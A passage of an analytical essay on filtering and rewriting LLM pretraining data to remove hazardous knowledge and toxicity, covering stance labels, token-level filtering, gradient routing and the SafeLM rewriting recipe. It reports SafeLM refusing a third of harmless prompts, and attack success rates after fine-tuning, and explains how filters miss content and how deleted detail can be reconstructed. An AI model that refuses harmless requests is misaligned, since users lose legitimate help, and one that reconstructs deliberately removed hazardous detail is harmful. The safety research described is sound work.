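| 0 | Mentions stereotypes or violence objectively, without promoting them |
| 1 | Implies a biased belief or hints at violence, but not explicitly |
| 2 | Clearly expresses a biased belief, without much aggression or any effort to spread it |
| 3 | Openly promotes hatred or the superiority of a group, argues persuasively for a stereotype, or calls for violence |

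The sum of the five scores determines how a text is treated. A text with a total of 3 or less is left unchanged, unless the total comes from a single score of 3. In that case, or if the total is 4 to 6, a language model adds a content warning explaining why the content may be harmful. If the total is 7 or more, a language model rewrites the text to remove the toxicity, keeping as much of the original style and wording as it can. If the text contains only a toxic belief, the model turns it into an argument against that belief.

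The scale makes the distinction a stance label needs, since a text can discuss an ugly subject at length and still score 0. Adding up the scores works less well. Two subjects can contribute at most 6 points, so an article that openly promotes racial hatred and calls for killings gets only a warning if it scores 0 on the other three. A text that scores 2 on three subjects and 1 on a fourth totals 7 and goes to the rewriter, although it promotes nothing. For a hybrid pipeline, the highest single score would probably be a better guide than the sum.

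Arnett and colleagues deliberately chose lenient cut-offs because public-domain text is scarce and they regard over-correction as almost as harmful to their work as under-correction. Violence received more scores above 0 than any other subject. Every model they tried as a labeller was very sensitive to descriptions of violent events. Their human annotators also gave a 1 to an old newspaper passage that they read as depicting a child's death, though they noted that it did not promote violence. Under the scale's wording, it should have scored 0. Part of the problem is that the violence category includes overly graphic description, which depends on what a text depicts, not whether it endorses violence.

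None of this helps identify hazardous content. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes the collection the scheme was built for, which has about two trillion tokens, and presents the toxicity classifier as a treatment for the old books and periodicals. The collection also includes many scientific papers, and a methods paper would score 0 on all five subjects however hazardous it was. The corpus team trained two small models on the collection, one of them on a filtered subset, but their reported tests cover grammar, story completion and everyday reasoning, so they don't show how warnings and rewrites affect a model's behaviour.

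*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages by intent, using three labels across five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. A Safe page is unrelated to these harms, a Topical page discusses one of them neutrally or for education, and a Toxic page promotes one or gives instructions for it.

Among three million labelled pages from three web collections, 2.1% to 4.1% of the pages in each collection were Toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% were Topical. In FineWeb, a filtered web corpus often used for training, 3.9% were Toxic and 10.6% were Topical. A filter that did not distinguish promotion from discussion would therefore discard nearly three pages of discussion from FineWeb for every Toxic page.

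The Toxic label combines hazard with stance. It covers both endorsements of terrorism and detailed guides to financial fraud, which a hybrid pipeline should treat differently. The Topical label covers tutorials on ethical hacking, so a procedure can escape deletion because its purpose is respectable. A methods paper with no visible link to any of the five harms would probably count as Safe. Either scheme could supply a stance label, but a curator would need to add a separate hazard label to each passage.

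### Six hard cases

A news report of an attack usually belongs in the corpus unchanged, but it can be hard to distinguish from harmful text because it contains the attackers' names, their slogans and perhaps a paragraph quoting their hateful statements. Mendu and colleagues found that pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without defending it accounted for most of their trained classifier's false alarms. For toxic pages about hate and violence, the classifier's precision was 59% and its recall 44%, compared with 92% and 88% for sexual content. The stance label should record the reporter's stance, not that of the person quoted. If the reporter also describes the attackers' method closely enough to pass the tests for specificity and contribution, the pipeline should delete those sentences and leave the rest of the story.

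The problem of voices is worse in novels, where a villain may argue for murder over several pages without anyone contradicting it. Arnett and colleagues tried an existing toxicity classifier on old texts, and it gave 0.99 out of 1 to an account of a drunken man who killed his mother. They judged the style literary and did not want to filter or edit such writing. (The classifier also gave 0.99 to a Bible passage about food and tithes, and 0.97 to a page of French church-bell inscriptions.) Rewriting a villain's speech as a responsible summary would ruin the book, so the default should be to keep fiction as written. A content warning is a reasonable compromise for a novel that is really propaganda. The exemption should cover only stance, because a working procedure is just as useful when a fictional chemist recites it.

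A manifesto with a manual attached is easier to label than it looks, because the two parts separate cleanly. The labeller should judge the manual as if a neutral author had written it. If it contains only boasting, errors and common knowledge, it has no hazardous core, and a rewriter can summarise it with the rest of the document. A sentence in the manifesto where the writer recommends another manual by title may be more troublesome. It contains no procedure and fails the test for specificity, but it is an attention hazard because it saves the reader a search. The pipeline should delete the title and keep the fact that the writer recommended such manuals.

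Most of a history of a weapons programme is about people, money, politics and dates, and a pipeline can keep all of that. The riskier passages explain how the engineers got past an obstacle. A pipeline can keep "The team spent a year on the wrong approach before finding a better one", but a version that names either approach may guide a reader, since even knowing which one failed saves a year of work.

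Cuts like these can distort the story. Smyth's account focused on physics that scientists already knew or could deduce and left out details of the chemistry and metallurgy, which helped give the false impression that the project had been all about physics. Other revealing information can't be cut, since a history of the bomb could hardly omit that it worked. Quist counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information, and Bostrom makes the general point that showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it.

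A safety guide meant to prevent harm may still be hazardous, because "never do this" describes the action as exactly as "do this". Bostrom warns that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. Most safety guides don't pose this risk, because they deal with accidents in kitchens and workshops rather than mass harm. A model that had never read them would also be worse at warning people. Deletion makes sense only for a specialised guide in which the prohibited action is a missing step towards a weapon. Even then, the pipeline can keep the general warning and the reason for it, and delete the conditions that would tell a reader how to cause the danger.

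The methods paper is the hardest of the six. Its stance is neutral, it may help many people do good work, and it consists largely of procedure, so cutting the hazardous core may leave only the introduction and acknowledgements. Lewis and colleagues argue that biological information, more than biological material, is increasingly the main security concern, and they support this with cases from scientific research. Availability is little help either, since such papers are published. The decision depends almost entirely on contribution. For most papers, even in a sensitive field, an expert would say that the method removes no obstacle to a weapon, and the pipeline should keep them. If the expert says that it does, or can't decide, the pipeline should delete the method, or the whole paper if little of value would remain.

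### Whether the line can hold

The line between procedural detail and discussion may not stay fixed, because whether a fact is harmless depends on who reads it and what else they know. Nieuwenweg, Trump and colleagues, in *Emerging Biotechnology and Information Hazards*, describe classifying information hazards as inherently subjective, because what a malicious person can do with a finding depends on their ability and imagination, and the people who judge the risk have political and cultural biases. Tolman's committee expected the importance of its criteria to change with general knowledge, technology and international politics.

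Language models make the problem worse in one respect. A hint that did not help one generation of models may let the next work out the missing step, and relabelling a document does not change a model that has already trained on it.

O'Brien and colleagues recognised this difficulty but did not try to solve it. They write that careful definitions of acceptable behaviour usually leave grey areas that people can exploit, and that they took performance on the existing biology benchmark, WMDP, as their target. This gave them a clear goal that other researchers could check, but it also meant that the benchmark's question writers had in effect decided where to draw the line. Those questions cover historical as well as technical knowledge, so the target included some of what a hybrid pipeline would treat as discussion. The experiment is strong evidence that filtering can hit a chosen target, but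 it doesn't show that WMDP was the right one.

The doubt about stability is justified, but a rule can still be useful. Many legal limits, such as the age of majority, are useful even though they are arbitrary at the margin. A usable rule has to produce consistent labels and include a default for doubtful cases.

Mendu and colleagues provide some evidence that people can label stance consistently. Two specialists, each with more than five years' experience of judging harmful content, independently labelled 491 web pages. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They discussed their disagreements and used the discussion to refine the guidelines. Agreement about hazard would probably be lower, because judging contribution takes technical knowledge as well as careful reading.

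Language models do most of the labelling in practice, and consistency is harder to maintain with them. Mendu and colleagues wrote their rule as a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which found 79% of the toxic pages. With the same prompt, Google's Gemini 2 Flash found 55% and its smaller Gemma 2 found 23%. Arnett and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku tended to score texts more harshly than people did, and GPT-3.5 more leniently. All of these models are old, and current ones may well follow written instructions more closely. Still, a developer who turns a written rule (sometimes called a constitution) into a classifier should test the rule and the model together, because changing the model can change how texts are classified even if the rule stays the same.

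The Manhattan Project's reviewers also argued about how to treat information that the release guide did not list. At first the Army let scientists publish an item only if the guide specifically listed it as unclassified. Several scientists protested that the guide was meant to give broad guidance and leave details to expert reviewers, and their view prevailed. When the director responsible for a document disagreed with its reviewer, a senior reviewer made the final decision.

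Experts cannot make judgments of this kind for a whole training corpus. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed roughly 1,200 documents, or about ten each, while the filter in *Deep Ignorance* had to sort more than 400 million. Experts can settle the most instructive disputes and add their decisions to the guidelines as examples, but nearly all other doubtful cases will fall under the default.

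A pipeline should delete a passage when its hazard is uncertain, but leave the wording alone when only its stance is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much when filtering for hazard, and Arnett and colleagues deliberately changed too little when filtering for stance. The consequences of each error may justify a different balance in a particular field.

A rule precise enough to apply consistently can itself be hazardous. Tolman's committee advised against circulating its whole declassification guide, because it gave an overall picture of the project, and recommended that reviewers receive only the parts they needed. A labelling guide for weapons-relevant text has the same problem, because the worked examples that keep labellers consistent would also show an outsider which details matter most. A developer can publish the tests and the defaults, and give each group of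 labellers only the examples from its own field.

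## What to cut: documents, passages or tokens

A curator who has a rule for recognising hazardous detail must still decide whether to delete the whole document, the passage, or only the tokens that carry the detail. Hazardous and harmless sentences often appear on the same page, and a pipeline that can only drop whole documents has to keep or delete them together.

Models can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from English documents that quoted a little of it. They also counted the medical tokens in a corpus of educational web pages. Only about 23% of the documents had none, 37% were more than one-tenth medical, and the remaining 40% or so had a smaller amount. A classifier for whole documents flagged 18% of them as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were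 medical. Deleting the flagged documents would discard as much non-medical text as medical text, and most of the remaining documents would still contain medical fragments.

### Medicine as a harmless stand-in

Rathi and Radford tried to produce models that knew little medicine but still knew biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They based their definition of medicine on the topics of medical exams, so it included symptoms, treatments and physiology but left out psychiatry, public health and childcare. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on unfiltered text, on text without the flagged documents, and on text filtered by token in two ways.

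The gentler way is loss masking. The training software measures each prediction by its loss, which is higher the less probable the model thought the actual token was. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but ignores their losses:

*L* = −Σᵢ *m*ᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model uses the medical tokens as context for later words but is never trained to produce them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a marker meaning "hidden". The model then learns nothing from the token itself, but it trains on broken sentences.

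Both methods need a label for every token, and no large set of such labels exists. Rathi and Radford made theirs with a sparse autoencoder. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers that are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct that list from a few active features out of thousands. Many of the features correspond to recognisable subjects.

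They took a published autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2. One language model described what each feature responded to, and another judged whether the description was medical. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were four or more standard deviations above their usual activity. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this step until it added no more tokens, so that all of "insert the catheter" would be labelled and not just the last word.

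Running Gemma over the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on it. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because they determine whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894.

This procedure suits medicine better than it would suit weapons-relevant detail. Medicine has its own vocabulary, and an autoencoder can easily have features for it. The steps that remove a real obstacle for a weapons-maker don't form a subject with its own vocabulary, and they may be described largely in ordinary words. Rathi and Radford warn that autoencoders for small models may lack the features to label more difficult domains.

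### What the filtered models lost

Their main measure is compute slowdown, which compares a filtered model's training compute with the estimated compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes because the amount of training text rose in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters would. The equivalent for document filtering is about 330 million parameters. Since 22 million is well below the smallest model in the comparison, the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending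 a fitted line beyond the data, and only its order of magnitude is informative.

On multiple-choice tests, the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other harmless subjects. To compare document and token filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford also trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced medical performance by the same amount, token filtering reduced biology performance less.

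Token filtering made the largest models at least ten times less likely to answer everyday health questions correctly. (The factor is 10 in the paper's text and up to 20 in a figure caption.) When asked about the common cold, the model trained with token removal said that a cold is a lack of heat. Document filtering had a milder effect. Delaying filtering until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

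The researchers then fine-tuned the models on medical papers to see how quickly they caught up with the unfiltered model. For comparison, they included a model that had undergone unlearning, which is further training that scrambles what a model has learned about a subject. At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much medical text to catch up as the unlearned one, and the loss-masked model needed 3 times as much. The token-removal model needed 13 times as much, nearly nine times the amount for the document-filtered model.

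A separate group reports a smaller advantage for token removal. In the medical experiments in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed 230,000 tokens of medical papers to catch up after token removal, against 100,000 after document filtering. Token removal raised the loss 2.4 times as much as document filtering did on medical questions and 2.3 times as much on biology questions, so on these figures it was stronger but not more selective. Glarou and Jaggi did not adjust the filters to do equal damage to medicine, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it is a reason not to count on token removal to spare neighbouring subjects.

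Using a finer unit also had a drawback. When Glarou and Jaggi penalised their smallest model for predicting medical text, penalising only the medical tokens had slightly less unintended effect on biology than penalising whole documents, but the model relearned medicine sooner.

Token filtering can remove small parts of a document, but both teams used it to remove nearly everything about medicine, and neither tested a narrow subject. Casper and O'Brien's doubt about deleting niche topics therefore applies to deleting tokens as much as to deleting documents.

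### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of bad labels by randomly flipping some between medical and non-medical. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping one label in ten would raise that to about 19%. The slowdown shrank steeply with the first few extra errors, then levelled off.

Random errors are probably less harmful than the errors a real classifier makes. A classifier that has never seen a certain style of laboratory notebook will miss the whole notebook, and a complete procedure is far more useful to an attacker than the same number of tokens scattered over a thousand pages.

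A curator with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold. In models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive loss masking gave a better trade-off between low medical ability and high general ability as the models grew. Rathi and Radford explain that an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. At any given size, however, more aggressive filters made models worse at everything. The approach also assumes that plenty of harmless text survives, which is reasonable for biology as a whole but doubtful for a small dual-use speciality whose few hundred papers might all score above the lowered threshold.

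Their results with rough labels are more encouraging for a hybrid pipeline. They trained token classifiers by giving each token the label of its sentence or document, and the filters were only slightly worse. Experts can therefore mark passages instead of tokens, which is much easier. A larger token classifier trained on labels from a very small one also outperformed the small one, but when they did the same with document classifiers, the larger one performed worse than the small one.

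### Teaching a model to refuse

A developer who deletes a subject will usually also want the model to decline questions about it, because the model may otherwise answer with confident nonsense. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of each. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did not learn which requests to refuse, and it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

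A further test fits their account of refusal as telling familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity separated medical from non-medical text well, but in small token-filtered models they struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. All medicine is unfamiliar to such a model in much the same way, so a developer could not easily teach it to refuse one deleted subject and discuss another.

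The account may also explain why document filtering failed, although the researchers did not test this. Dropping documents leaves medical words scattered through the others, which blurs the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text. The failure was less severe when they taught the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence.

Toxicity is different because a model that has never trained on an abusive post has still encountered nearly every word in it, in novels, court reports and recipes. To recognise the abuse, it has to identify how someone is using the words, which is harder without examples. Easier refusals are therefore a reason to delete hazardous knowledge but not hateful text.

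For hateful text, loss masking is a possible alternative to rewriting. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) repeated the last four billion tokens of a one-billion-parameter model's training, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit posts that a toxicity filter had rejected. Compared with training normally on the same posts, masking the loss on the toxic sentences produced a model that wrote much less toxic text and whose internal activity better distinguished toxic comments. They did not compare masking with rewriting or test resistance to attack.

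A second experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why masking is riskier for hazardous detail. They fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. The model then used a name in only 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training. But when a question supplied the name, the model still gave a fully correct answer 20.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training and 3.5% before fine-tuning. It had learned to associate the facts with the names, even though it was never trained to output the names. In the same way, a user who already knows one masked term in a procedure might get the model to produce the text around it.

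### One paragraph cut three ways

Suppose that a bitter magician's memoir contains this paragraph, and that the workings of the illusion are the detail to delete:

> The theatre opened in 1911 and burned down twice. Its audiences were sheep, and I loved making fools of them. For the vanishing lady, set the mirror at 45 degrees behind the left-hand post. In nine years not one of them noticed the glass.

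| What the pipeline cuts | What reaches the rewriter |
|---|---|
| The document | Nothing |
| The passage | The theatre opened in 1911 and burned down twice. Its audiences were sheep, and I loved making fools of them. In nine years not one of them noticed the glass. |
| The tokens | The theatre opened in 1911 and burned down twice. Its audiences were sheep, and I loved making fools of them. For the vanishing lady, set the (gap) at (gap) behind the (gap). In nine years not one of them noticed the (gap). |

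Dropping the whole document protects the secret best, but it also discards the history of the theatre and an example of contempt that a rewriter could have explained. Dropping only the passage keeps both, but it also leaves in "the glass", from which an alert reader could infer that the method uses a mirror or a window. The token classifier catches that word because it checks every token, but it leaves a sentence with an obvious gap that a reader may try to complete.

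The token row applies only when tokens are removed. Loss masking leaves the text unchanged because the mask is only an instruction to the training software. A rewriter would therefore receive the whole method, including the mirror and angle, and the mask would no longer line up with the new wording. This means loss masking works only for text that the pipeline keeps word for word.

A sensible compromise is to score tokens but delete passages. The token classifier flags the hazardous detail, including stray clues such as "the glass", and the pipeline deletes the sentence or step containing each flagged token. In this example, it would delete the last two sentences and pass the first two to the rewriter. Rathi and Radford compared only document-level and token-level filtering, so passage cuts remain untested, though they should perform somewhere between the two.

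### What a gap gives away

Research on redacting private documents offers a parallel. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that predictable formatting and surrounding text can reveal redacted words. In the paper's own test, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tries to fill in the missing words of a redacted document, and the measure is the share of redacted tokens it recovers. *RedacBench* (2026), a benchmark for redaction by language models, raises a similar concern that current methods give a "false sense of privacy".

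Curators could borrow the recovery test, preferably on a stand-in subject, since a model able to fill hazardous gaps already has the hazardous knowledge. A strong model may also fill a gap from memory, so its success would be weak evidence that a new model could work out the missing detail from the context alone. Procedures may be harder to protect than names, because someone who understands mirrors can work out a deleted angle from first principles, which is impossible with a stranger's name.

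A detail missing from one document may also survive as hints in others, which a model can combine, as it did with the unnamed cities in *Connecting the Dots*. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can arise in practice from harmless text that passes a filter. With loss masking, the masked tokens also stay visible as context, so researchers can observe a reduction in risk in experiments but cannot guarantee one. *Surprise Masking* (2026), a paper on filtering private data, acknowledges this weakness in its own method.

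The best evidence against the worry that models will fill in deleted text is that token removal, which leaves the most gaps, was the most effective method in the medical experiments. If those models had been good at filling gaps, they would have learned more medicine. But they had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that much larger models could learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that filtering misses.

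With little extra work, a pipeline can make deleted detail harder to reconstruct. It can close up the text after a cut, because leaving a marker for each missing token would reveal how much was deleted. It can also cut the same detail from every near-copy of a document. The rewriter's instructions should specify how to handle an abrupt join.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part of the network

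Gradient routing avoids the choice of what to cut from the text by removing part of the model instead. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every parameter. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) controlled which parameters each example could adjust. To remove a subject, they added extra units to the network, directed most of the learning from labelled text on the subject into those units, and deleted the units after training.

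The method's main attraction is that it tolerates missing labels. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues directed learning about the token "California" to one place in the network, and learning about related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" ended up there too. They call this absorption. Once a region specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to adjust the same region. Filtering lacks this tolerance, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

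In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much leaks out of the reserved region. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, unlabelled. After deleting that region, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, it did worse on biology than models trained on filtered text, and relearning the subject took as much text as it did after strict filtering. Training took about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

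*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that works in larger models, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language a removable module each, and closely matched filtering. When only half the data was labelled, an 800-million-parameter model with the modules removed did as well on those subjects as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training. A filtered model did as well as an ordinary one would after 85%, so filtering left much more of the unwanted knowledge in place. The researchers do not know how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

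A developer could also keep the complete model for trusted users, such as medical researchers, and release the reduced one to everyone else. But the developer would then have to train on the hazardous text and guard a model that has learned it, a risk that deletion avoids. Gradient routing also doesn't change the tone of the surrounding text, which would still need rewriting. It may be most useful for passages whose hazard is uncertain. Shilov and colleagues let such text train the whole network and rely on absorption to contain most of what is hazardous in it, whereas a pipeline that can only delete has to remove all of it to be safe.

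## How to rewrite the remaining text without restoring what was deleted

The most detailed public method for rewriting harmful text is the one Maini and colleagues used to train SafeLM. A hybrid pipeline can reuse most of it, but has to change its central instruction because they wanted to keep as much information as possible.

### The SafeLM recipe

The recipe starts with a model that uses a written rubric to give each document a safety score from 0 to 5, choosing the highest score that applies. Mild swearing gets a 1. Minor insults and passing mentions of politics or religion get a 2. Stereotypes without aggression get a 3, as do brief mentions of weapons or self-harm. Slurs, extremist beliefs and detailed references to illegal activity get a 4, while hate speech, threats and instructions for harmful acts get a 5. A good deal of ordinary journalism gets a low score and is still sent to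 the rewriter.

The scoring is also inaccurate. Minder and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to regrade 975 documents that a published version of the classifier had scored 5. It gave the same score to only 2.7% of them and judged 61% benign. The false alarms included domain-registration records, safety data sheets and source code. Maini and colleagues used a different corpus and a pair of classifiers, so their error rate may have differed.

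Text that scores 1 to 3 goes to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. A program picks one of a dozen formats at random, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a children's video or a conversation between a parent and a child. The published formats are all for pupils of about 11 to 14, and most of them share three rules:

1. Keep all the core ideas of the original.
2. Before or after any sensitive idea, explain why it is sensitive.
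3. Make every sentence safe when someone reads it alone.

The third rule guards against a model repeating a sentence without its context. Suppose a rewrite contains "Many people blamed the newcomers for the fire. They were wrong." The first sentence breaks the rule because it can be repeated without the correction. "Many people wrongly blamed the newcomers for the fire" follows the rule.

Maini and colleagues developed these rules by trying to stop the model from leaving things out. An early prompt asked for a summary that avoided explicit details, but the summaries omitted critical information. A second prompt asked for an educational framing with a disclaimer, which made the text wordy and still lost key points. They got much better results by asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud and telling the model to "Retain as much knowledge as possible". They also asked GPT-4o how to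 change the prompts so that the model would omit less.

One example starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes the bodies of three Black victims and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rest of the page is website clutter. In the rewritten version, a child who has seen the picture asks a parent about it, and the parent explains that lynchings are a painful part of the country's history and had a lot to do with racism.

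The rewrite adds moral context that the page lacked. But although the rewriter was told to keep every idea, the part that Maini and colleagues print leaves out Duluth, the year, the number of victims and the trade in souvenirs, which is arguably the most revealing fact on the page. It also describes the victims as hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't mention.

The model turned text that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues. It wrote a harmful request based on the text, then a reply in which an assistant politely declined, explained the problem and, where appropriate, suggested an alternative. The researchers replaced the speakers' labels with personal names or roles, such as student and teacher, to add variety. The model then rewrote these dialogues as moral-education articles about the ethical principles behind the refusals, in the style of an educational website.

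### What each step contributed

Maini and colleagues added the recipe's steps one at a time and measured each model's attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics. The full recipe lowered the rate from 38.8% to 8.4%.

| Training text | Attack success rate | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | |
| Only text that scores 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
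| Plus rewritten text that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral-education articles | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus harmfulness tags | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Every step after filtering helped. Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain, but by their figures it brought the smallest of the four. The size of each step's gain also depends on the order in which they added the steps. Rewriting looks most effective when compared with safe text alone, but filtering and rewriting together lowered the rate by only 5.2 points compared with unfiltered text.

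The tags produced the largest drop, which is also the hardest to interpret. A harmfulness tag is a marker meaning "potentially unsafe content", which the researchers inserted at random at about 5% of positions in unsafe text. The model learns where the marker tends to appear. When the model generates text, a method called SafeBeam uses this knowledge to compare several continuations and discard the half most likely to lead to the marker. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, judge the tags substantially less effective without SafeBeam, so some of the drop may come from the way the model generates text. The tagged models also saw some tagged examples during instruction tuning, but those can't explain the whole effect, since a model trained on the tags only at that stage had a rate of about 30%.

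Evidence conflicts on whether this approach makes models less helpful. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful and found no increase in refusals. On other tests, Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, against 13.6% to 17.2% for their own models of the same size. When they fine-tuned SafeLM's base model with their own method, refusals fell to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Much of SafeLM's tendency to refuse therefore seems to come from its fine-tuning. The refusal dialogues may also contribute. If many of the documents that score 4 or 5 are harmless, the rewriter has to invent an objectionable request from a text such as a safety data sheet, and the model is then trained to refuse it.

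### Why hazardous detail needs the opposite instruction

A better rewriter would have kept the place and date of the Duluth lynchings, but it would also keep the steps of a hazardous procedure. The rule about isolated sentences doesn't prevent this, because a single step usually sounds harmless. "Set the mirror at 45 degrees" is safe by itself, and so is every other sentence in the magician's method.

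The refusal dialogues can leak hazardous detail in the same way. Maini and colleagues told the rewriting model to write a request "containing problematic elements from the original text". If the original contains a procedure, parts of it can reappear in the request, and the training data includes the request as well as the refusal. The moral-education articles are less risky because their prompt steers the rewriting model away from the specific request.

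Li, Tang and colleagues compared deletion and rewriting directly, in an artificial world of compounds and their effects on health. Stating what a compound does is acceptable there, even if the effect is bad, because a patient may need to know about side effects, but starting from a bad effect and naming a compound that causes it is harmful. The researchers trained 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens of such statements.

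Attacks that manipulated only the model's input succeeded 30.6% of the time when the harmful statements were deleted, and 43.0% of the time when they were rewritten to describe the outcome as dangerous. After harmless fine-tuning, the rates were 43.2% for deletion and 62.0% for rewriting. The rewritten statements still linked each compound to its harm, and describing the outcome as dangerous did not reliably stop the model from using that link.

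Deletion also did badly, because the statements about side effects gave the same links in reverse, and the model could turn them around. When the researchers deleted every mention of a bad effect, attacks almost never succeeded, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. The experiment probably understates how well deletion would work on a long procedure, because in its artificial world every dangerous fact has a harmless counterpart that states the same link in reverse. The models were also tiny. Still, the comparison between the two treatments is fair, and it favours deletion for hazardous facts.

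### Delete, withhold, rewrite, check again

A hybrid pipeline can avoid this problem by working in a fixed order:

1. Find the hazardous passages in the original text and delete them.
2. Give the rewriter only the text that remains.
3. Forbid the rewriter to add specific details of its own.
4. Classify the rewritten text for hazard, and delete whatever fails.

The rewriter should receive only the text that remains after deletion, because a model cannot copy a passage that is missing from its prompt. Sending the whole document with an instruction to skip the dangerous part would be simpler, but the safety of the corpus would then depend on a small model following that instruction in millions of documents. The postcard example shows how loosely such a model can follow instructions. The prompt also shouldn't describe the missing passage, because a rewriter told that a method is missing may write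 about it. The pipeline should likewise generate refusal dialogues only from text that has already been through deletion.

The rewriter can still restore a deleted detail from what it learned in training, just as Llama supplied the trees. Models that write better pose a greater risk because they have usually learned more facts. The instructions should forbid any name, number, material or step that is absent from the input. If a deletion leaves an abrupt transition, the rewriter should leave it as it is or bridge it with a general phrase.

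A stronger safeguard would be a rewriter model trained on filtered text, which would have little hazardous detail to restore. This appears to be untested. The rewriter would still need the second step, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous information in the prompt.

*Recycling the Web* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrites web pages to make them better training material, and a small classifier then filters the results for quality. Half of the classifier's 400,000 training examples came from the rewriter's own output. A classifier that filters for hazard should also be trained on rewritten text, because one trained only on scientific papers might not recognise a hazardous method from those papers in a podcast for schoolchildren.

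The second check should also use a different classifier from the first. If the first classifier catches 90% of hazardous passages and the second catches 90% of the rest, only 1% remain. Running the same classifier twice could leave close to 10%, because it will probably miss many of the same passages both times.

Listing the numbers and technical terms that occur in the output but not in the input is a more useful check for restored detail than counting phrases from a word list, which is not enough on its own. Maini and colleagues found far fewer harmful phrases after rewriting, but they point out that the count should not reach zero, because the new text has to name what it explains.

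The magician's memoir shows what that test can catch. After deletion, two sentences remain for the rewriter.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Input to the rewriter | The theatre opened in 1911 and burned down twice. Its audiences were sheep, and I loved making fools of them. |
| Acceptable rewrite | The theatre opened in 1911 and burned down twice. A magician who worked there despised the audiences and enjoyed fooling them, although they had come in good faith to be entertained. |
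| Rewrite that fails | The theatre opened in 1911 and burned down twice. A magician who worked there unfairly despised the audiences for never noticing the mirror. |

The failed version is fluent and expresses disapproval of the contempt, so a stance classifier would pass it. But it contains the word "mirror", which appears nowhere in the input. The pipeline should drop that sentence instead of retrying, because repeated attempts would eventually produce a version that passes the classifier, whether or not it is safe.

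### Adding a comment instead of rewriting

Instead of rewriting the surrounding text, a developer can leave it unchanged and add to it. Arnett and colleagues added content warnings, and Maini and colleagues added tags. Two newer methods add more than warnings or tags.

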